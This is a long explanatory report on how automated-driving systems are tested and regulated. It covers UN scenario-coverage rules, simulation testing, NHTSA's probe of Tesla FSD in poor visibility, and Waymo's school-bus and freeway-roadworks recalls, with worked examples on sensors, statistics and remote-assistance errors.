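Other coverage measures can show that a list of scenarios is incomplete. Engineers can calculate what share of the time in hours of recorded driving, or of the road users recorded, their scenarios describe. If the scenarios account for 90% of the time, engineers know they have to examine the remaining 10%. This works only for situations that occurred during the recording, so the list will usually still lack very rare ones.

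Manufacturers also have to test at the boundaries of the ODD. The blog Safe Autonomy (2020) gives the example of a car designed for the dry weather of Las Vegas, where it occasionally snows. Snow puts the car outside its ODD even if it hasn't left the city, so testers need to know whether it recognises the snow and stops somewhere sensible. The clauses quoted by Foretellix cover this case by requiring tests at and beyond the boundary, and in situations where the ADS has to start its fallback.

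### Searching for failures in simulation

A fixed set of tests spreads its runs across the whole range of conditions, while a search uses each run's result to choose the next. In the cut-in example, the software might score each run by the distance left over, then change the parameters to reduce that distance.

| Run | Gap | Speed difference | Braking | Distance needed | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
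| 1 | 30 m | 10 m/s | 6 m/s² | 13.3 m | 16.7 m |
| 2 | 30 m | 12 m/s | 6 m/s² | 18.0 m | 12.0 m |
| 3 | 20 m | 12 m/s | 6 m/s² | 18.0 m | 2.0 m |
| 4 | 20 m | 12 m/s | 5 m/s² | 20.4 m | −0.4 m (collision) |

Here the search finds a collision in four runs. Real searches vary many more parameters and may need thousands of runs, but can still find failures far sooner than random sampling. MITRE's *Advancing the Use of Simulation in ADS Safety Assurance* (2024) explains that simulation suits this work because it endangers nobody, can run faster than real time, and allows tests that would be too risky or complicated on a road.

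A search that always moves towards a smaller margin can settle on a mildly bad case and miss a far worse one elsewhere in the range. It can also produce situations that no real driver would create, such as a car swerving across three lanes in a second. Engineers must discard those, but they might also discard a real danger because it looks improbable.

The credibility of a failure found this way also depends on the simulator's accuracy. To check it, engineers can run the same concrete scenarios on a track and in the simulator and compare the results. Suppose the simulated distance left over differs from the measured one by up to a metre. The third run, with 2 m to spare, is then a credible pass. The fourth could be a pass or a failure, because its overlap of 0.4 m is smaller than the simulator's error, and only a track test on a wet surface can show which. The comparison is valid only for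 conditions similar to those on the track, so good agreement in the dry is little evidence that the simulator accurately models the spray behind a lorry.

The regulation therefore requires test environments, including virtual tools, to meet credibility criteria. Guidance from the University of York on testing highly automated driving also says that engineers must validate a simulation before using it to justify less testing in the real world. It adds that simulation can show how a system copes with known triggering conditions but is weaker evidence about unknown ones, so some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary. Programmers build a simulated world from things they know about, so it will not include a tunnel floor whose puddles look like a collapsed road unless one of them adds it.

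Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, reports that simulators also have difficulty reproducing complex road layouts, the behaviour of other traffic, weather and surface materials, and that they need better sensor models. Some simulations leave out the sensors and give the decision-making software an accurate list of nearby objects. A simulator of that kind could not have reproduced the Cruise fault, because it would have supplied the pedestrian's exact position. Similarly, testing insulin pumps on simulated patients can miss problems that depend on factors the patient models leave out.

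The regulation combines virtual, track and real-world testing, and assessors judge the coverage of all three together. Simulation covers a wide variety of conditions, track tests use real brakes and sensors, and road tests expose the car to situations that nobody planned. Assessors will have to combine the results carefully, because testing late detection in a simulator and wet brakes on a track does not show how the car handles both at once.

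"End-to-end" systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perceiving the road to deciding what to do, further complicate testing. Japan told the drafting group that these systems can respond flexibly and depend less on detailed maps, but that their decisions are hard to interpret, their behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. Some useful tests may also be impossible. For instance, engineers cannot feed a model a false impact location if it contains no separate estimate of that location. Japan has proposed identifying the issues first and considering amendments later.

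### When has a manufacturer tested enough?

Foretellix quotes the central requirement as "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries". Each manufacturer must state its method, its measures and its targets. Foretellix presents coverage as a pass/fail criterion, and an authority may indeed reject a safety case whose coverage is poor. However, none of the clauses it quotes gives a number. It also claims that miles driven do not count as evidence under the regulation, which goes further than those clauses do, since real-world testing is one of the three kinds required. (How much mileage can prove is a separate question, which Waymo's crash record illustrates.)

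The lack of a number reflects a disagreement among researchers. Critics of scenario testing say it has no agreed stopping rule. A developer whose car has passed 10,000 scenarios can't say how likely it is to crash next year, because engineers chose those scenarios for their difficulty or variety, not in proportion to how often they happen. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, a 2025 review of the research, finds that the studies are fragmented and share no unified approach to validating or evaluating these systems. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) describes scenario-based testing as the dominant approach in simulation, but lists several competing criteria for choosing scenarios, including risk, coverage, representativeness and complexity.

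An invented pair of faults shows why the objection matters.

| | Fallen cyclist | Car cutting in |
|---|---|---|
| How often the situation occurs | Once in 10 million miles | Once in 10 miles |
| How often the software mishandles it | 1 time in 10 | 1 time in 10,000 |
| Resulting failures | One per 100 million miles | One per 100,000 miles |
| Expected failures in 1,000 test runs | 100 | 0.1 |

The cut-in fault causes 1,000 times as many failures on the road. Yet 1,000 independent cut-in test runs would have about a 90% chance of missing it, while the cyclist fault would show up almost immediately. A team that fixed what it found would report eliminating a hundred failures but leave the road almost as dangerous as before, unless the cyclist failures were far more severe. Something similar occurs in ordinary software. Adams studied large IBM systems and found that more than 60% of the faults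 each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

One defence of scenario testing is that it need not be exhaustive, as long as the manufacturer can argue that no remaining gap is large enough to create an unreasonable risk. The regulation's own position is similar. This gives the manufacturer a reason to stop testing, but it is still difficult to decide which risks are unreasonable.

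Another approach, developed in 2026 for collision-avoidance software in aircraft, is to find the attributes that affect safety most and focus on them. If only six of the ten attributes matter, the number of combinations falls from 9,765,625 to 15,625, and a simulator can run them all in an afternoon on a modest number of machines. The risk is that an attribute dismissed as irrelevant may have no effect by itself but a large effect when combined with others, as a wrong lane edge on a map did in San Francisco.

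The most useful reply may be to measure behaviour as well as conditions. The regulation's annex, as Foretellix quotes it, allows manufacturers to measure coverage of both the scenarios that go into a test and the competencies that the ADS demonstrates during it. A thousand cut-ins that never require hard braking don't test emergency braking, however varied the weather. Measuring behaviour could have helped Cruise. Its tests might have covered an excellent range of pedestrians, streets and lighting, but a table of behaviours would have had a row for moving off after hitting a person, probably with a count of zero. Someone still has to think of each behaviour to include, but a list of the things a car can do is shorter and easier to complete than a list of everything that can happen to it.

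None of these replies shows how to convert a coverage figure into a crash rate. That requires knowing how often each situation occurs and how often the car mishandles it, and engineers know least about the rare situations that worry them most. The objection is therefore right about what scenario testing can prove. But that doesn't justify driving on public roads until faults appear, because the faults would endanger other road users. Scenario tests are a good way to find faults, as long as the pass rate isn't treated as a measure of safety.

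In practice, whichever authority receives the application will decide what is reasonable, and other countries may then recognise its approval. When Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements for authorities also apply to the countries that receive an approval, the British representative replied that they apply only to the authority granting it. Manufacturers could have an incentive to apply where the assessors are least demanding. The drafters have set up a workshop, running until November 2028, to encourage countries to apply the rules uniformly.

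### Reports from the road

After approval, the manufacturer must still monitor its vehicles in service and report significant safety events to the authorities, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. Every vehicle must also carry a system that records safety-relevant data. These requirements partly reflect an expectation that the tests will miss things. They also provide information that the tests don't, about how often each situation occurs on the road.

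Crashes are too rare to give much early warning, so regulators are also interested in near misses. The European Commission tested two possible warning signs on SHRP2, a set of human driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. In separating crashes from normal driving, distance to the vehicle ahead had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.883 and time to collision had an AUC of 0.832. Even with these scores, most alarms would be false because normal driving is so much more common than crashing. Neither measure would have detected that a stopped car was about to drive over a pedestrian.

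The definition of a reportable event matters for the same reason. One proposal for the guidance counts it as a failure when the ADS does not reach a safe state in the way the manufacturer's safety case describes. Cruise's car did roughly what its designers intended after a side impact, so such a rule might not have made its behaviour reportable, although a collision that injured someone would presumably be reportable anyway. The drafters removed wording about where the car stops and agreed to return later to the question of stops that contribute to a collision. Canada has separately proposed requiring the ADS to select a suitable resting position, such as the lane, the shoulder or a parking space, and try to reach it.

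The Netherlands has proposed auditing how companies manage their AI, so that they would not need a new approval every time a software update changes a model. This would let manufacturers correct faults quickly, but it would also place a great deal of trust in the audit, since an update can create a need for new tests.

### The United States and self-certification

The United States voted for the global technical regulation, but it does not approve vehicles before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the federal regulator, NHTSA, can investigate and seek a recall if they turn out to be defective. Under the 1998 agreement, the country is expected to begin adopting some or all of the new rules into national law. If it decides it can't, it must explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*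 (2026). In the same document, NHTSA asked the public whether the draft conflicted with existing federal standards and how it might affect innovation.

Self-certification lets a company put an improvement on the road without waiting for an official to understand it, and the public doesn't have to depend on an authority's ability to judge a technical argument. The disadvantage is that no federal assessor has to read the safety case before the car carries passengers. States can fill some of the gap, as California does with its permits, but a car may be legal in one state on evidence that another would reject.

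The contrast is sharpest for vehicles built without a steering wheel or pedals, such as Tesla's Cybercab and Zoox's robotaxi. If a federal standard assumes that a driver has controls, the maker must show that the vehicle complies anyway or obtain an exemption. Both routes concern equipment, and completing either shows little about whether the software can handle a car cutting in on a wet motorway. The UN forum amended about 90 older regulations to also cover vehicles without a driver's controls, and put the requirements for driving into the new ones.

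NHTSA is now revising its own guidance on automated driving. On 31 July 2026 it invited comments on a list of possible chapters, including ones on safety cases, remote assistance, testing methods and behaviour after a crash. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027. The revised guidance will be voluntary for manufacturers.

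## Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after the company reported four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. Fortune (2024) reported that one of the crashes killed a pedestrian. FSD (Supervised) is Level 2 driver assistance, which a human must supervise.

FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began moving away from radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver. NHTSA calls this the degradation detection system, and the investigation is mainly about whether it works.

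### Nine crashes and an open case

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) and a companion document of the same title describe the investigation's two stages so far.

| | Preliminary evaluation | Engineering analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 17 October 2024 | 18 March 2026 |
| Vehicles covered (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Model years | 2016–2024 | 2016–2026 |
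| Crashes | 4 at the start, 9 at the end | The same 9, plus 6 recent incidents that may be related |

The nine crashes killed one person and injured another. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the software either failed to detect common conditions that were impairing the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA learned of further crashes in similar conditions from Tesla's answers, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

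The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023 and, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, involved a 2021 Model Y. Tesla filed its crash report seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. The timing suggests but does not prove a connection. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though it would not necessarily have prevented them.

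Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes would require knowing how far the cars drove in similar conditions. The count may also be too low. Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes these could have led to under-reporting. A separate audit, opened with NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), concerns Tesla crash reports that arrived several months or more after the crashes.

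Outsiders can check little of NHTSA's investigation. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the case page were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. The article explains that an upgrade to an engineering analysis means NHTSA has found enough to suggest that a safety problem may be real and significant. The upgrade does not mean that the agency has found a defect.

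In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on individual crashes, Tesla's tests and its driver alerts. By mid-October the agency had neither announced a recall nor closed the case.

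### What sun and fog do to a camera

Each pixel in a camera collects electric charge in proportion to the light that reaches it, up to a maximum. Beyond that, the pixel is saturated and more light doesn't change its reading.

Suppose a camera pixel can record up to 10,000 units of light, and a dark car reads 100 against a road that reads 200. When low sun shines into the lens, light scatters off the glass and any dirt on the windscreen and spreads across the image. If the scattered light adds 2,000 units everywhere, the readings become 2,100 and 2,200, and the car is less than 5% darker than the road. If it adds 10,000, both pixels reach their limit and the car disappears from the image.

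A shorter exposure stops the pixels from filling but leaves the shadows too dark, so many car cameras combine several exposures. Software can subtract an even veil, but not the random variation in the light, which grows with the square root of the amount collected. If each unit is one detected photon, the 100-unit difference between car and road is about seven times the random variation in the road pixel without a veil (√200 ≈ 14), but only about twice the variation with the smaller veil (√2,200 ≈ 47).

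In April 2025, Tesla said it had developed "direct photon-counting". According to NHTSA, Tesla credits this technique with eliminating the degradation that glare causes. Using the sensor's raw counts, before ordinary processing compresses them, could preserve a small difference, such as that between counts of 2,100 and 2,200. But it could not recover a car from saturated pixels, and it would not remove fog. NHTSA has asked for Tesla's test results and for a list of the vehicle hardware that can use the technique.

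Fog droplets are typically around 10 micrometres across, many times the wavelength of visible light, which they scatter strongly. They deflect some of an object's light away from the camera and send stray light into it, so contrast falls with distance. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which contrast drops to 5%. An object at distance *d* in visibility *V* therefore keeps about e^(−3*d*/*V*) of its contrast. When visibility is 100 m, a lorry 50 m ahead keeps about 22%. Dust has a similar effect, though its particles vary more in size. Spray from a lorry also wets the windscreen.

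### What other sensors would add

Lidar times the echoes of its own laser pulses, so it works in the dark. In fog, however, each pulse travels out and back through the droplets. If the droplets scatter laser light about as strongly as visible light, the echo from the lorry is only about 5% as strong as in clear air at 50 m, and about 0.25% as strong at 100 m. Nearby droplets also return echoes, which software can mistake for an obstacle.

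Fog barely scatters car radar because the waves are about 4 mm long, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet. Heavy rain does weaken the signal, because raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength.

Radar's main drawback is its lack of detail. The smallest angle it can resolve is roughly its wavelength divided by the width of its antenna. With a wavelength of 3.9 mm and a 10 cm antenna, that is 0.039 radians, or 3.9 m at a distance of 100 m, which is wider than most traffic lanes. A camera that spreads a 50-degree view over 2,000 pixels can separate points about 4 cm apart at that distance. The radar may therefore detect a stopped car but be unable to distinguish whether it is in the lane or on the shoulder. Bridges, signs and drain covers also return echoes, so many systems discount stationary objects.

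How much combining sensors helps depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose that in fog a camera misses 20% of stopped vehicles and a radar misses 10%, independently of each other. A car that brakes when either one detects something misses 2%. But it also brakes for the false alarms of both, and braking hard for a drain cover on a motorway could cause a rear collision. If the car brakes only when both detect something, it misses 28%, more than with either sensor alone.

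Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has defended switching off radar by arguing that when sensors disagree, it is unclear which to believe. This is a real difficulty, but without radar the car relies on the camera even when the camera is wrong. It also loses useful evidence, since a strong radar echo with nothing in the matching part of the image may mean that the camera's view is impaired. A car with only cameras has to detect poor images from the images themselves.

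Even with radar, a car in thick fog might detect the lorry ahead and still lose its lane, because radar can't detect lane markings. It can't detect the colour of traffic lights either. Rain heavy enough to affect both cameras and radar would also break the assumption that they fail independently.

The papers Tesla gave NHTSA include one called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system, and has asked for the tests and internal discussions behind it. Its contents are not public. Playtech, a Romanian technology site, cautions in *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* that the document's title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical scenario.

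### Recognising that the view is poor

Tests in glare, fog and dust have to measure both how well the software perceives the road, such as how far away it can detect a pedestrian in fog, and whether it detects that its perception has worsened. Software with poor perception can still be reasonably safe if it detects the problem early enough to slow the car or alert the driver. Poor perception is dangerous when it goes undetected, because the software can report no obstacles both when the road is empty and when glare hides it.

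The second ability matters more when the software depends on a human to take over. At 65 mph a car travels 29 metres per second. Suppose a vehicle has stopped ahead, the driver takes 2.5 seconds to respond to a warning (the middle of Exponent's range in the Cruise case), and the car then brakes at 7 m/s².

| Warning before the car would reach the obstacle | Distance at the warning | Result |
|---|---|---|
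| 1 s | 29 m | Hits it at 65 mph, before the driver has responded |
| 3 s | 87 m | Hits it at 57 mph |
| 4 s | 116 m | Hits it at 34 mph |
| 5 s | 145 m | Stops with 12 m to spare |

The driver needs about 4.6 seconds to respond, so an alert just before the crash would help almost nobody. Someone already watching the road may respond faster, and someone dazzled by the same low sun may respond more slowly.

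The car could also reduce the risk by slowing down. If fog limits detection to 50 m on a wet road where the car brakes at 5 m/s², and the software responds in half a second, the car can stop within that distance from about 45 mph. If the driver has to brake instead and takes 2.5 seconds to respond, the limit is about 29 mph. But the software will not slow the car for fog unless it detects that its range has fallen.

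Earlier warnings can mean many false ones. Suppose the cameras' view is poor in one of every 100 minutes of driving, and the software classifies each minute with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. In 10,000 minutes it gives 95 correct warnings and 495 false ones. When about five in six warnings are false, drivers will start to ignore them, and a developer will be tempted to make them rarer or less obtrusive.

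In 2024 Tesla made its "FSD Degraded" alert less obtrusive by changing its colour from red to yellow and removing the chime. Tesla may have had a good reason, but a driver who is looking away from the screen, even to watch the road, can easily miss a silent message. NHTSA has asked for any studies behind the change. It also wants to know whether Tesla's efforts to reduce false braking in poor visibility made the software miss more real hazards.

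The agency's letter would work well as the outline of a test. In it, the agency asks for the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sun. It asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view after it appears, how long it takes to issue an alert, and how long after the alert it disengages. The agency also asks which conditions the system can't recognise.

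### Making bad weather to order

In 2021, the American motoring organisation AAA tested driver assistance in four cars on a closed course, simulating rain with a nozzle mounted above each windscreen. Automatic emergency braking failed to prevent a collision with a stopped vehicle in 17% of runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph. With lane-keeping assistance on, the cars left their lane in 69% of runs.

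In AAA's experiment, a nozzle sprayed water onto the windscreen but not into the air ahead of the car. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how a wet windscreen affects the camera than about driving in a storm, which would also shorten the sensors' range and reduce the tyres' grip.

In March 2025, the engineer and video presenter Mark Rober tested a Tesla Model Y by driving it towards a child-sized dummy on Autopilot, a more basic Tesla system than FSD. The car stopped when bright lights shone at it, but hit the dummy in artificial fog and in very heavy artificial rain. A car with lidar stopped each time. These demonstrations had too few runs to show how often either car would fail, and FSD might have behaved differently.

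Other researchers add simulated weather to recorded images. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis and colleagues (2019) applied 15 kinds of image corruption, including fog, snow, frost and blur, at five levels of severity to three image datasets, one of them of city streets. The performance of standard object detectors fell to as little as 30–60% of their performance on the clean images. Training the detectors on images repainted in artistic styles recovered part of the loss.

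This method is cheap, and it is repeatable because every detector receives the same fog. But that benchmark lays a fog pattern over the whole picture regardless of distance, whereas real fog hides a distant lorry much more than a near one, so the scores can't be converted into a detection distance in metres. Better simulations use the depth of each point in the scene, though they still need an accurate model of how the lens and sensor respond.

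Fog chambers expose real sensors to real droplets, but the droplets may differ in size from those in natural fog. Few chambers are long enough to test detection at motorway distances. Lamps can dazzle a camera without matching the brightness of the sun. Artificial weather is therefore most useful for comparing sensors or software versions. To predict performance on the road, engineers would have to compare the chamber results with recordings made in real fog of the same measured visibility.

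### The driver as a component

Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers that the system can't drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times, according to *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026). SAE's definition of Level 2 supports this position. A practical argument for it is that a driver who is watching the road can see fog without help from the software.

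The objection is that if safety depends on the driver's attention, that attention is part of the system and testing should cover it. NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have realised that conditions were impairing FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

Better driver-assistance software can lead to more crashes if it makes drivers less attentive. In a hypothetical example, one version makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its wary driver catches 99.9% of them, which leaves one crash per million miles. An improved version makes such an error every 10,000 miles, but its driver has relaxed and catches only 98%, which leaves one crash per 500,000 miles, twice the earlier rate. This tendency is called automation complacency, which Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes as a loss of vigilance when a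 car handles routine driving smoothly.

The same article reports a crash in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026, in which a Tesla entered a closed section of freeway and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was on, and nothing so far shows that poor visibility played a part.

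Drivers' beliefs about the system also affect how closely they watch. In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla or Musk and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Musk writes that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying that it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Another accompanies a video in which drivers dance and move their seats back until the steering wheel is out of reach. Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, had already questioned Tesla about statements that an update would reduce the need for driver attention. These statements weaken the argument that Tesla's message to drivers has been consistent, though they don't show what the drivers in the nine crashes had read or believed.

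Tesla may have tested its drivers' attention without publishing the results. NHTSA has asked for any research on how quickly drivers react when they have to intervene, and how hand position and other activities affect their reaction time. It has also asked how Tesla recruited the participants, because professional test drivers who expect a failure don't represent ordinary owners well.

A fair test would recruit ordinary owners who had used FSD for months, put them in artificial fog on a closed track, and measure the time from when the cameras first lose range to when the driver brakes. Half could receive the red alert with a chime and half the silent yellow one. People who know they are in an experiment probably pay more attention than usual, so good reaction times would be closer to a best case than to those on an ordinary commute.

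## Waymo's recalls over school buses and freeway roadworks

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. Its cars are Level 4 automated driving systems (ADS), so passengers, unlike Tesla owners using FSD, don't have to watch the road. Waymo owns all its cars and can update the whole fleet in about two weeks, but two updates did not fully fix the faults they were meant to fix. Its cars kept driving past stopped school buses after one update and kept entering closed freeway lanes after the other. As far as the public record shows, neither fault has injured anyone.

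### A school bus in Atlanta

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The arm is a hinged stop sign on the side of the bus. The rule protects children crossing the road in front of the bus, whom other drivers may not see until too late.

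On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, steered right to clear the front corner of the bus, turned left across its front and drove away along its left side. It passed close to students who were getting off, and then passed the extended stop arm. Michigan Public (2025) reported that a local television station showed video of the event. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

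Waymo told reporters that the car had approached from an angle at which the lights and stop sign were not visible, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*. That would be a failure of perception, but when Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars in December, its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), gave a different cause. The software had long included features to keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. Cars waiting for a school bus then began to drive on because the software classified them as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle.

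There may have been two faults. The first event Waymo links to the recall happened on 22 September, the same day as the Atlanta incident, but that car slowed to 5 mph without stopping, so it may not be the Atlanta car. If the Atlanta car couldn't detect the lights, correcting its priorities would not have kept it in place.

The fault behind the recall is a regression, meaning a change to one part of the software broke something that had worked before. As with late braking on a wet road, separate tests of the new predictions and the yielding features could have missed the fault because it appeared only when the two ran together beside a school bus.

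NHTSA had noted that Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles, and inferred that similar events had probably happened before. According to Waymo's filing, the behaviour began with the August release. If so, most of those miles are poor evidence about the software in use in September. Phil Koopman makes this argument in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, and adds that a new fault would raise the question of how it got through Waymo's validation.

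### Counting violations before and after the update

Austin's school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing them, so the city has the best count. In a letter of 20 November 2025, the Austin Independent School District listed 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. According to the letter, as quoted by Government Technology, one car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Atlanta's public schools knew of six more cases.

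In its filing, Waymo links only 12 citations to the recalled behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November. Even if all 12 came from Austin, Waymo's count leaves out at least seven of the district's 19 cases. Some of the omitted cases may have had another cause.

Waymo installed the update between 5 and 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district counted five violations in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of the cars involved may not yet have received the final version. The district told CBS News of a 20th citation by 1 December, which it said came after the update was complete.

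One violation in two weeks is weak evidence that the update helped. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, two weeks would bring three violations on average. If violations occur independently, the chance of seeing one or none is e⁻³ × (1 + 3), or about 20%, even if the update changed nothing. Thanksgiving also fell in those two weeks, which makes a low count even more likely. Waymo nevertheless said in early December that it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation.

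Violations continued into 2026. In November NHTSA opened a recall query (an investigation into whether a recall has worked) covering 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents known to the agency happened after Waymo finished the repair. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

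That reply deserves some weight because, at the old rate, Waymo's cars would have received about 30 citations in Austin between the end of March and early November, assuming about 20 weeks of school. The chance of receiving none at that rate is practically zero, so something must have changed in Austin, whether in the software, the routes the cars take at school times or how the district records violations.

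But a robotaxi is cited only if a camera or a person sees it pass a school bus. Koopman points out that most reports came from Austin because its buses have cameras, while those from Atlanta depended on chance witnesses. A lack of citations in cities without bus cameras is therefore weak evidence that robotaxis stop for buses there. The record since March also does not show why Waymo's cars kept passing buses for months after a repair that the company had described as successful. NHTSA's query is meant to determine the reason, but the agency had published no findings by the end of November 2026.

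### The agent who answered "No"

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one of the later violations in detail. The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no divider.

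1. A Waymo car with nobody aboard approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three cars with human drivers passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth human driver passed the bus, in the lane next to the Waymo car.
5. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
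6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the driver behind it did the same.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or explained why the agent gave that answer. It is also investigating other cases in Austin, including an incident two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route.

This sequence differs from the fault in the December recall. According to the NTSB's account, the car moved off after an agent told it that there were no active signals. Nothing in the account suggests that the software had classified the car as blocking the bus. Even if the November update worked as Waymo intended, this car would still have broken the law. Repairing one cause of violations does not protect children at bus stops from the others.

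It also reverses the usual idea of a human as the backup for a machine. The car had correctly stopped and would have been safe if it had stayed there, but the human's answer made it less safe.

The wording of the question may have contributed, because it combines whether the vehicle is a school bus with whether its signals are active. An agent who mistook the bus for another vehicle would answer "No", as would one who recognised the bus but couldn't see the lights. Agents who could not tell had no obviously correct answer, unless the interface also let them say so.

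### Testing people as well as software

Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing that the company uses remote staff when a car meets a situation it can't handle on its own, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. The staff therefore see cases selected for difficulty, and their accuracy on easy ones matters little.

Even a very good agent would make a worrying number of mistakes. Suppose a fleet sends 1,000 such questions a month and the bus has active signals in 800 of them. If agents recognise the signals 99% of the time, they would still let eight cars pass a loading school bus every month. If a car needed a "No" from two agents who made mistakes independently, that would fall to about one car a year. In practice, both agents would be looking at the same dark or blurred video, so their mistakes would often coincide.

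Testers should show the agents recordings with known correct answers, at the picture quality and delay of a real connection. Some should show buses at an angle, in low sun or partly behind a lorry. The recordings should appear without warning during ordinary shifts, so that agents don't know which cases are tests. Testers can then calculate the agents' sensitivity and specificity, as they would for a diagnostic device, and compare different wordings of the question.

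The car's response to the agent's answer needs a separate test. Engineers can give the software a false "No" in simulation while the stop arms are visibly out, and check whether the car moves. Because a false "No" can send a car into the path of a child, while a false "Yes" delays traffic for perhaps a minute, the software could ask again or stay put whenever the answer conflicts with its sensor data. An answer can also become outdated if the bus driver switches the lights on just after the agent has looked.

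Outsiders can't tell how much of this Waymo does. On 3 December 2025, almost six weeks before the East Oltorf Street event, NHTSA asked the company in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria under which the car or an agent may decide to proceed. It also asked how Waymo designs changes to the agents' interface. Senator Edward Markey later reported that Waymo and six other companies refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. He also found that only Waymo used agents overseas, and that a substantial share of its agents held no US driving licence. That is a reasonable concern about people who advise cars on American traffic law, but it doesn't explain the January event, in which the agent was in Michigan.

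School Bus Fleet reports that hundreds of Waymo's cars also stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles during a power cut in San Francisco. A remote agent can easily help one car at a dark traffic light, but a blackout can make hundreds of cars send requests at once. In a hypothetical case where 600 cars each need 30 seconds of an agent's time and 40 agents are on duty, the last car is stuck in the intersection for seven and a half minutes. Tests of remote assistance therefore have to include many simultaneous requests, and the cars need somewhere safe to wait if no answer comes.

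### Into the closed lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, and later added Miami and Austin. Roadworks are difficult for driverless cars because cones override both the painted lanes and the stored map. Roadworks are also dangerous. La Nación's *El DMV de California prohíbe vehículos sin conductor en las autopistas* (2026) cites federal figures of about 850 deaths in American work zones in 2024, about a fifth of them pedestrians or workers.

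| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix, six times in all | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved its response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active works in the Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | | Updated the software of the recalled cars and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
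| 1 October to 6 November | Entered closed freeway lanes eight times | Narrowed the conditions for freeway driving |
| 9 November | Entered closed freeway lanes three more times | |
| 11 November | | Suspended commercial freeway rides everywhere |

Waymo explained the spring events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles. It said the cars entered the roadworks because the software wrongly prioritised other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the roadworks. These are different faults. In the first, the car detects the cones but drives between them because it gives more weight to avoiding something else, so training the software to recognise more cones would not help. In the second, the car fails to detect the construction zone.

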